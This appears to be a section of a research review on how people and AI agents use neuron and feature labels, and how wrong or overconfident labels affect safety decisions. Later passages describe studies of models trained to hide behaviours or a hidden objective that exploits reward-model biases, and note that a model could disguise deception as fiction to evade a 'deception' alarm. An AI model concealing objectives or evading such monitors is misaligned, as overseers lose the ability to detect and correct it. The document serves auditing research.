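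Ratings of verbal labels don't show whether people can use them. Raters are usually asked whether a description matches a neuron's top inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so it doesn't penalise labels that are too broad. Asking people to predict activations is more informative but slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) needed about 25 minutes per participant for two neurons from a sparse autoencoder.

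*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how the form of a label affects its readers. The researchers wrote labels in a small formal language with separate symbols for an exact string, the forms of a word, a category such as colours, a context, and "or". Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for labels from one common method that writes ordinary sentences. The researchers showed one kind of label or the other to 24 AI experts, who wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that shouldn't. The score was the strongest activation on the first three phrases minus the activation on the fourth. The experts did as well or better with the formal labels on 9 of 12 features.

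According to one label written as a sentence, "expected to" often indicates anticipation or prediction. This misled a participant into thinking the feature would not activate on "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to", but it activated strongly. Other labels were too short, such as "Days of the week", which led many people to write single words like "Monday". These barely activated the feature, which responds to days within full sentences. Extra words helped only when they gave the reader information about when the feature fires.

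The formal language could express some disjunctions clearly. The label for a feature that fires on conjunctions in political text listed the words "and" and "or", so readers knew exactly what to write. "Clothing or Ernest" is also easy to read. But labels for features with many unrelated triggers became long lists of words and punctuation marks that Boggust and colleagues call incoherent.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the predictions of readers given a single-concept label with those of readers given a label with several concepts for the same unit. PRISM's small human check tested something else.

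We can still estimate how many mistakes a longer label can cause before it does more harm than good. On the earlier test of the invented neuron, with half firing passages and half random text, a perfect reader would be right about 80% of the time with "ships" and 95% with "ships or contracts". If the reader misapplies the longer label in a share e of cases, their accuracy is

0.95 × (1 − e) + 0.05 × e = 0.95 − 0.90e

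This falls to 80% when e is about 0.17, so the longer label is better unless it causes mistakes in more than one case in six. A third subject that accounts for 2% of the firings would raise the best possible accuracy by only one percentage point, and extra mistakes in about 1% of cases would cancel that gain. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that careful readers make few extra mistakes, so the second subject is probably worth including. The case for including very rare subjects is much weaker.

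### Putting the main part first

Sorting the parts by their share of the firings, largest first, is the simplest way to make a long label easier to use. Suppose a reader sees the invented neuron fire on a passage about ships or contracts and reads the label until a part fits. They read 1.33 parts on average if "ships" comes first and 1.67 if "contracts" does. Sorting is less useful for predicting whether the neuron will fire, because most passages fit neither part and the reader has to check both regardless of order.

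A layered display shows the main part of an explanation first and the rest on request. It could start with "ships, and one other subject", so the reader knows something is missing. For the feature that responds to days of the week, the second layer could add that the days should appear within full sentences. But if people stop after one case that fits, as Siu and colleagues suspect, many will never open the second layer.

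The closest test of layering used an AI agent as the reader. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 30.9% when it could also read summaries of 50 test conversations and open any full transcript.

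The summaries seem to have directed the agent's attention. They helped it find excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a behaviour related to animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. This suggests that the first layer should mention every important subject, even if the details come later. It doesn't show that layering itself is harmful, because the conversations mostly covered a narrow set of scenarios, many of them about sabotage.

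A third option is to give the full description to a model and let the reader ask it questions, such as whether the neuron would fire on a particular lease. OpenAI's scoring method already uses a model to make such predictions. The description can then be as long as necessary, because the reader doesn't have to read it. But someone who asks only about ships may never learn that the description also covers contracts, and the model can give wrong answers. In AuditBench, activation oracles were among the most useful tools for examining a model's internals, and they improved on chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours. However, the tool collected the oracles' descriptions in a fixed way, so this didn't test whether the agent could ask good questions.

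### When the reader is an AI agent

Much of the interpretability research in 2026 uses AI agents to read labels and run experiments. An extra concept in a label slows a person by a few seconds, but this delay hardly matters for an agent. An agent can also check the parts of a label one at a time, and *NeuronScope* already splits its descriptions this way. This makes longer labels more attractive, but irrelevant material can still distract an agent, and the agent can still misread the evidence.

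AuditBench tested how well an AI agent could find a model's hidden behaviour with different tools. The most successful tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, then gave the agent the prompts and all the answers. With these tools, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 52% to 58% of runs, so it could make use of a large amount of text. A tool based on sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. It collected the 50 most active features at each token and kept only the positions where those features seemed to share a theme. If each feature's label listed three concepts, the agent would have to consider 150 concepts at each position instead of 50, and most would probably be irrelevant to the hidden behaviour.

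Sheshadri and colleagues found that even tools that turned up good evidence often didn't help the agent using them. The agent used them too little, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a correct guess. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and stronger agents may do better.

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer agents on the reverse problem. Each agent received a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and had to find the best feature for it among 131,072 in a Gemma model. The agent could write its own test texts, up to 64 at a time, and see how strongly the features responded. The researchers compared its choice with a feature experts had picked.

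| Score out of 100 | Best agent | Experts' feature |
|---|---|---|
| Separating texts with the concept from other texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Making the model write about the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |

The agents designed sensible comparisons but often misread the measurements. A mixture explanation contains more numbers to misread. For example, an agent could mistake a share for a rate. Explaining what each number means would add almost no work for an agent, but it would make the label longer for a person.

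The benchmark also requires a single feature per concept, so it can't measure how well agents handle units with several triggers. Researchers could test this more directly with AuditBench by running the same agent on the same models twice, once with single-concept feature labels and once with longer ones. They should also check what the agent reports to the people it works for. If it reads the label "ships or contracts" but reports only "ships", those people are no better off than if the label had left out contracts.

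## How stated certainty changes people's trust in explanations

When an agent reports only "ships" for a neuron that also fires on contracts, the people it works for can't tell that anything is missing. They have to judge from the wording how far to trust the label. In most of the many experiments on this kind of judgement, explanations did little to help people notice when an AI was wrong, and in several they made people follow its wrong answers more often. Stated doubt can prevent some of these mistakes, but it can also make people less willing to follow good advice.

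These experiments concern predictions and advice, not neuron labels. Typically, a participant sees an AI's answer to one question, with or without an explanation, and decides whether to accept it. A neuron label is a claim about how a neuron will behave on any text, and the person reading it is often a researcher who could test it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people react to confident or doubtful wording than of how many mistakes a wrong label would cause.

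### Explanations and agreement with an AI

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw some facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group got no explanation. The others got one that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The prediction was the same in each case, so a more persuasive explanation didn't mean better evidence.

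The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but they led people to follow the AI's predictions more often, whether those were right or wrong. The effect was small. After allowing for differences between the two tasks, the type of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. Accuracy did not fall as the explanations became more persuasive, contrary to what the researchers had expected, but an exploratory analysis suggested that persuasive explanations made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

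*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small benefit from adding explanations to AI advice. The odds of a correct decision were 16% higher with an explanation, with a 95% confidence interval from no effect to a 33% increase. Someone who is normally right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time at 16% higher odds. The explanations didn't measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell wrong advice from right. Accuracy can improve even if people don't get better at spotting wrong advice, because following an AI more often helps if the AI is usually right.

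Other results depend on the task and the kind of explanation. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations did not make people significantly better at matching their reliance on an AI to its correctness, and they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. But *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which explanations of causes helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable.

### Showing a percentage or a second answer

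An explanation is only worth adding if it helps the reader more than a simple statement of confidence does. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people, who decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so it got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short written argument.

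On all three tasks, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence percentage did better than either people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people without help. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference on any task, and accuracy for beer reviews was 88%. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%, possibly because most of those mistakes were easy to spot.

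Bansal and colleagues also tested something close to a label with two candidates. In one version, the AI highlighted evidence for both possible answers. For example, it was 62.7% confident that one book review was positive, and it highlighted both the most positive and the most negative sentence. In an adaptive version, it showed both sides only when its confidence was below about 89%, and otherwise explained just its own answer.

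In the low-confidence cases, people who saw explanations for both sides agreed with the AI less often than people who saw only one side. But their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because someone who doubts an answer still has to find a better one. Participants were also less likely to rate the two-sided explanations as useful. A neuron label with a second candidate, such as "ships, or possibly contracts", might similarly make readers more cautious without making their predictions more accurate. The second candidate would help more if readers used it to choose what to test.

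### Mistakes that people miss in a clear explanation

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people correct a model more easily when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

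People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. Everyone then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high.

People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Based on the reported test statistics, the difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment (1,250 people) and 0.3 in the second (750 people). The effects are small, but they go against the expectation that a clear explanation makes mistakes easier to notice.

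Two changes to the procedure helped. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note about the apartment's unusual layout, and the harm from showing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the amount of detail had distracted people from the layout.

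Both changes would be easy to try with neuron labels. A tool could prompt researchers to describe a few firings in their own words before it shows them the label. It could also display warnings about specific cases, such as "no employment contracts tested" next to the label "ships". A general warning that labels can be wrong would not direct researchers' attention to contracts.

### Flaws that nobody has mentioned

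In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied flaws that people might not know to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a tag added to the pictures. Adding the signal to a picture switched a flawed model's answer to the category associated with that signal more than 85% of the time.

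The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge models that classify dog breeds. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the models might rely on irrelevant signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
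|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Important pixels highlighted | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the three explanations gave the flawed models a median rating of 3, while people who saw none gave them a 4. The explanations therefore seem to have reduced trust somewhat, but not enough for people to reject the models. The median fell below the midpoint only for people who had a warning and saw the importance of named concepts. That method measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept the user supplies, so it can reveal the tag only if somebody already suspects it.

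In separate tests on medical and dog images, the highlighting methods also gave false alarms, often marking the tag when the model did not rely on it. A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some methods can reveal unknown flaws. But it evaluates the methods themselves, so it doesn't show that people would notice the flaws.

This experiment is probably the closest of these to neuron labelling, because participants judged a whole model instead of a single answer. Lists of concepts miss the same thing in both settings, as the neuron mislabelled "African chameleon" showed.

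Expertise doesn't seem to prevent over-trust. According to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey in which many data scientists over-trusted explanations, especially those from widely used tools. It adds that people tend to accept SHAP's charts without questioning them. A survey can show that over-trust is common, but it can't show how much of it the explanations cause.

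Experts may also have trouble with explanations that include probabilities. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who used a tool that weighs the evidence for and against a prediction. Most used it successfully but struggled with prior probabilities, which are how likely each answer is before seeing the evidence. A researcher needs to understand prior probabilities to know where a figure like "ships only, 88%" comes from.

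### What a model knows and what its readers think it knows

A language model's explanations can sound equally confident whether its answer is well supported or close to a guess. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information readers lose as a result. In their first experiment, 122 people read a model's answer to an exam or trivia question, with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to the answer.

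AUC measured how well each set of probabilities separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The three models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while their readers scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. On the exam questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in three different lengths. People's confidence rose with each step in stated certainty and with length, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a statement of confidence with no reasons. This could be a problem for labels that list several concepts, because readers may take the extra length as a sign of better evidence.

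To test the effect of matching the wording to the model's own confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the two matched. Readers estimated more accurately how likely these responses were to be right and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most participants didn't know the subjects well, so they couldn't replace doubtful answers with better ones. Across the exam-question experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

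The exact phrase matters as well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different introductions:

| Introduction to the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

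All of these percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is 40 points, and a labelling model could easily use either phrase for the same amount of evidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that models' hedges often don't match their internal confidence. If a labelling tool uses such phrases, its builders should assign each one to a range of measured accuracy instead of letting the model choose.

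### Doubt that leads people to check

Stated doubt improved people's decisions in an experiment where they could look up the answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong.

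| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. The impersonal hedges had smaller, nonsignificant effects in the same direction. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain in accuracy to people accepting fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some.

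People in the first-person group were about equally accurate on hedged answers (75.7%) and unhedged ones (73.6%), so the hedges may have made them more careful with all answers, not just hedged ones. They also reacted to individual hedges, searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Being able to check answers may explain why doubt improved decisions here but not in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Like Kim and colleagues' participants, a researcher who doubts a neuron label can check it, in this case by running the neuron on new text.

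People's stated willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when it hedged in the first person, and one participant called its answers too non-committal to trust. The AI was also wrong half the time, which made hedging more useful than it would be with a more accurate system. Suppose a hedge leads people to reject 15 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also 3 more of every 100 right ones. If half the answers are wrong, people gain 7.5 correct decisions per 100 answers and lose 1.5. If only a tenth are wrong, they gain 1.5 and lose 2.7, so the hedge does more harm than good. At these rates, it helps only if more than one in six answers is wrong.

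### Ranges and vague statements of doubt

Researchers who write labels may worry that admitting doubt will make readers distrust all their work. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested a similar worry about official statistics in four experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. One text gave the number of unemployed people in the UK as 1,484,000. Some readers also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

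Combining the four experiments gave these average effects, in standard deviations, compared with stating the number alone:

| Effect on readers | Numerical range | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range made readers see the number as uncertain but reduced trust only slightly, with no significant effect on trust in the source. Single words such as "estimated" or "around" had no detectable effect, so readers might not see a label that starts with "probably" as doubtful either. In a further test with 1,531 readers of a real *BBC News* article, a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem slightly less certain but did not significantly reduce trust.

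Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, using COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in 12 countries. One text said that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and some readers also saw the range, 10% to 34%. Ranges again had little or no effect on trust in the number and none on trust in its source, while vague statements of uncertainty could reduce both. A second study of 2,309 people in the UK found that ranges also had little effect on trust when the statistics were forecasts.

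These averages hide some disagreement among readers. According to a review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of people in earlier studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

Readers may also notice a range without paying attention to its width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, readers did not find the number significantly more or less uncertain. The researchers suggest that readers had no context for judging whether a range was wide. With only 10,000 passages for the invented neuron, the margin of error around the IoU for "ships" is too wide to show that "ships" is a better label than "contracts". Readers might not realise this from the numbers either, so the label should state it directly.

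### When every label carries a hedge

A hedge such as "may respond to" helps readers find wrong labels only if it appears more often on those labels than on correct ones. Putting it in front of every label would be honest, but it wouldn't help readers tell which labels are wrong.

Current models' confidence only partly separates their right answers from their wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of this separation on realistic factual questions and finds AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. It gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers.

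We can apply similar numbers to labels. Suppose 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the labelling model's confidence has an AUC of 0.78. If the confidence scores for right and wrong labels form two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that puts a hedge on 200 of the wrong labels will also put one on about 300 of the 750 right ones:

| Labels | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hedge | 300 | 200 | 60% |
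| Without a hedge | 450 | 50 | 90% |

These hedges are useful to a researcher who reads them correctly. A researcher with time to test 500 labels will find 200 of the mistakes by testing the hedged ones, but only about 125 by testing labels at random. But if the hedge is "I'm not sure, maybe" and researchers react like the people in *Relying on the Unreliable*, they will ignore nearly all the hedged labels, including the 300 right ones. Stating that about 60% of such labels are right would give them a better reason to test the labels before discarding them.

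Hedging some labels could also make the rest look more reliable than they are. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the unhedged ones, even though both kinds were equally likely to be right. People who never saw a hedge agreed with 80.9%. The researchers did not test whether the difference between 84.7% and 80.9% was more than chance, but it would be natural to assume that an unhedged answer had been checked in some way. In the example above, 50 of the 500 unhedged labels are wrong, and a researcher who tests only the hedged labels won't find them.

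## What wrong or overconfident labels do to safety decisions

People who oversee an AI model can act on a label in at least four ways. They can raise an alarm when a feature labelled "deception" fires, clear the model after an audit because that feature never fired, amplify or suppress a feature to change how the model behaves, or switch off a feature to remove dangerous knowledge.

Nobody seems to have published a case in which a wrong label led a developer to release a dangerous model. There is direct evidence that labels can mislead people about what steering a feature will do, and that features have failed to capture what auditors were looking for. Both problems could plausibly harm real decisions, but so far this is an inference.

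### What it means when a "deception" feature fires

Suppose a feature labelled "deception" fires in 60% of the transcripts in which a model deceives someone and in 5% of the others. If 10% of all transcripts are deceptive, 1,000 transcripts divide up like this:

| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Feature doesn't fire | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

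A reader who sees only the word "deception" may treat the 57% as certainty and the 4.5% as zero. The percentages also depend on how common deception is. If only 1% of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, the feature fires on 6 deceptive ones and about 50 others, so a transcript on which it fires has an 11% chance of being deceptive. A label should therefore give the two error rates instead of a single probability, so that readers can combine them with their own estimate of how common deception is.

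Suppose a company wants to stop an AI agent's task whenever the feature fires, and wrongly stopping a task is twice as bad as letting a deceptive one continue. Stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of deception is above two-thirds. Someone who trusts the label alone will stop all 105 tasks, preventing 60 deceptions but wrongly stopping 45 tasks, a net result of 60 − 2 × 45 = −30. Someone who knows the chance is 57% will ask a person to look first.

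A mixture explanation could help more. Suppose 36 of the 45 false alarms are on fiction in which a character lies, and none of the deceptive transcripts are fiction. The label would read "deception by the model, 57% of firings; lying characters in fiction, 34%; other, 9%". The company could then ignore firings on fiction and stop the other 69 tasks, of which 60, or 87%, are deceptive. The net result is 60 − 2 × 9 = 42. With the label "deception, or fiction about liars", the company would already know to check for fiction, but the percentages let it estimate how much checking would help. If a model could disguise real deception as a story, ignoring fiction would let it avoid being stopped.

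When the feature doesn't fire, the chance of deception falls only from 10% to 4.5%. An auditor can get stronger evidence from many transcripts of the same model. If the misses are independent, the chance that the feature misses five deceptive transcripts in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But the misses may share a cause. If the feature responds to false statements and not to misleading omissions, a model that deceives only by omission will never activate it, however many transcripts the auditor collects. The label "false statements by the model" would at least give the auditor a reason to test omissions separately.

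False alarms also add up across transcripts. The feature will fire in about 5 of every 100 transcripts from an honest model, so an auditor who requires no firings would fail nearly every honest model.

### Features and neurons as alarms

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a similar task. The goal was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from the training data. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations and need very little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

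*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion. Features occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of those methods did not consistently improve results. Simpler methods also did about as well as features at finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data. The paper leaves open whether features are useful for other tasks.

These experiments measured whether features contain the right information, not whether their labels are correct, because a classifier can use a feature without anyone reading its label. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, also argued in the discussion of DeepMind's post that even an autoencoder that split a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not beat an ordinary probe at this task.

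Still, the results should worry anyone who plans to use a labelled feature as an alarm. One reader of the post suggested that a feature might track a concept close to harmful intent but with slightly different boundaries. The label "harmful intent" would then look right on familiar prompts and prove wrong only on unfamiliar ones, where an alarm is needed most.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* uses labels more directly. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons based on their strongest passages, their automated descriptions and the words they promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who has such examples should therefore probably train a classifier. Neurons are more useful when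 nobody has collected examples of the behaviour, but without examples the developer can't measure the neurons' error rates.

### Steering a model by its labels

The clearest evidence that labels can mislead comes from feature steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to a model's activations or subtract it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on the model's general knowledge. The researchers then measured how steering within that range changed the model's answers to questions about stereotypes and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

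| Feature | Effect on its own topic | Effect on another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias rose 10% | Age bias rose 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers rose 50% | Anti-immigration answers rose 21.6% |
| A feature about immigration | Anti-immigration answers changed 3.9% | |

Someone who wanted a less biased model might well amplify the "gender bias awareness" feature, and would get a more biased one. The label came from the texts that activate the feature, which don't show whether amplifying it makes the model more or less biased. The researchers suggest that the model may have put too much emphasis on gender. Someone who wanted to change the model's answers about immigration would have had far more effect with the abortion feature than with the immigration feature, although the abortion feature didn't seem to activate on text about immigration.

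Some of the labels were useful. Amplifying the feature labeled "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, and tended to reduce bias in all nine categories. A feature for left-wing ideologies made anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers less common, as its label suggests. The study covered only 29 of millions of features. The researchers estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, so small differences may be noise.

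The side effects don't necessarily mean that the labels are wrong. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic found that changing the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering. Opinions on abortion and immigration tend to go together in the text that models learn from, so either method may shift both. "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" could be an accurate label for what activates the feature, but it would be a mistake to read it as a complete list of what steering the feature will change.

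In other cases the label itself is wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features in each layer and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They found several labels that didn't match what the features did:

| Label | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
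| References to exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| References to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts | More than 96% of all tokens |

The second label contains an "or" but is still wrong. It lists two uses of a word, while "the word 'exposure'" would have been shorter and covered all three. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model answered a question about camera settings without mentioning exposure, and it stopped recommending protective glasses in response to a prompt about chemical experiments. If the label were "camera exposure", a developer who wanted to change how the model talks about photography would have no reason to expect the loss of safety advice.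 With the current label, a developer who wanted fewer warnings would not expect the effect on photography.

Labels were no better as a guide to choosing among features with similar labels. Five features in one layer had labels about coffee, and the researchers chose ten words or phrases to fit each label. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly, after rescaling, in only two of the five sets. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but fired on different words and changed the model's output in different ways.

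The strength of the steering also mattered. The baseline model named baseball as its favourite sport. When the researchers amplified a tennis feature slightly, the model named soccer. It named tennis only at twice that strength.

Ronge and colleagues picked these examples to show what can go wrong, so the examples aren't evidence of how often it does. They also found features that matched their labels well, including one for expressions of sadness and one for lists. They argue that a method for safety-critical use shouldn't have failures that are this easy to find. This argument is strong against steering with a feature chosen only by its label, but weaker against using a feature that has been tested extensively.

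Steering a model with a feature can have unwanted effects even when the feature's label is correct. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a model steered towards refusing harmful requests also refused safe requests more often and did worse on general benchmarks.

### Removing knowledge or an unwanted cue

A wrong label can cause two kinds of error when a developer tries to remove knowledge from a model. If a developer switches off the invented neuron labelled "ships" to make a model forget about ships, this may also change how the model handles contracts, and it leaves intact whatever the model uses on the quarter of ship passages where the neuron never fired. With the label "ships or contracts", the developer could foresee the first error but not the second.

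Results on removing knowledge with features are mixed. DeepMind's team listed it among the tasks where sparse autoencoders had disappointed them. But in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) changed features only under certain conditions and made a model worse at answering harmful questions without hurting its performance on harmless ones.

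A model that gives fewer correct answers after being trained to forget something may still have the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and comparing neurons before and after the training helped to show how. This suggests that "unlearned" can be an overconfident label for a whole model, but it isn't evidence about wrong labels for neurons.

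Labels may be more useful for removing a cue that a model shouldn't rely on. In an experiment Marks describes, a classifier guessed people's professions partly from their gender. Researchers read the labels of its features and switched off those related to gender, without needing a dataset that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, which Marks accepts as a sign that the task was easier than it had seemed. A wrong label does limited damage in an experiment like this, because researchers can measure whether the classifier still depends on gender.

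### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a test of whether auditors can uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a research paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To pass, an auditor must discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit flaws in reward models.

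In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with AI agents as auditors. Access to a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help the agents. It revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. A label such as "chocolate in recipes" can be accurate without explaining why the model adds chocolate, and joining 47 such labels with "or" wouldn't explain it either.

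In earlier work, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. An auditor may therefore find no feature for a hidden objective only because the autoencoder saw too little text about it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known. The figure for real models may be very different, but clearing a model because no "deception" feature fires assumes that the autoencoder has found one.

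The agents did better with natural language autoencoders, a newer tool that describes a whole pattern of activations in a few short paragraphs. They could use it to find the hidden objective without seeing any of the model's training data. The descriptions sometimes referred to the odd habits as known reward-model biases. When the researchers trained the tool on a later layer, however, its descriptions often mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

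Simpler methods can work as well. Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning did well in the original test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents only the data from the first stage of training, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, which made the new tool close to a distraction in that setting.

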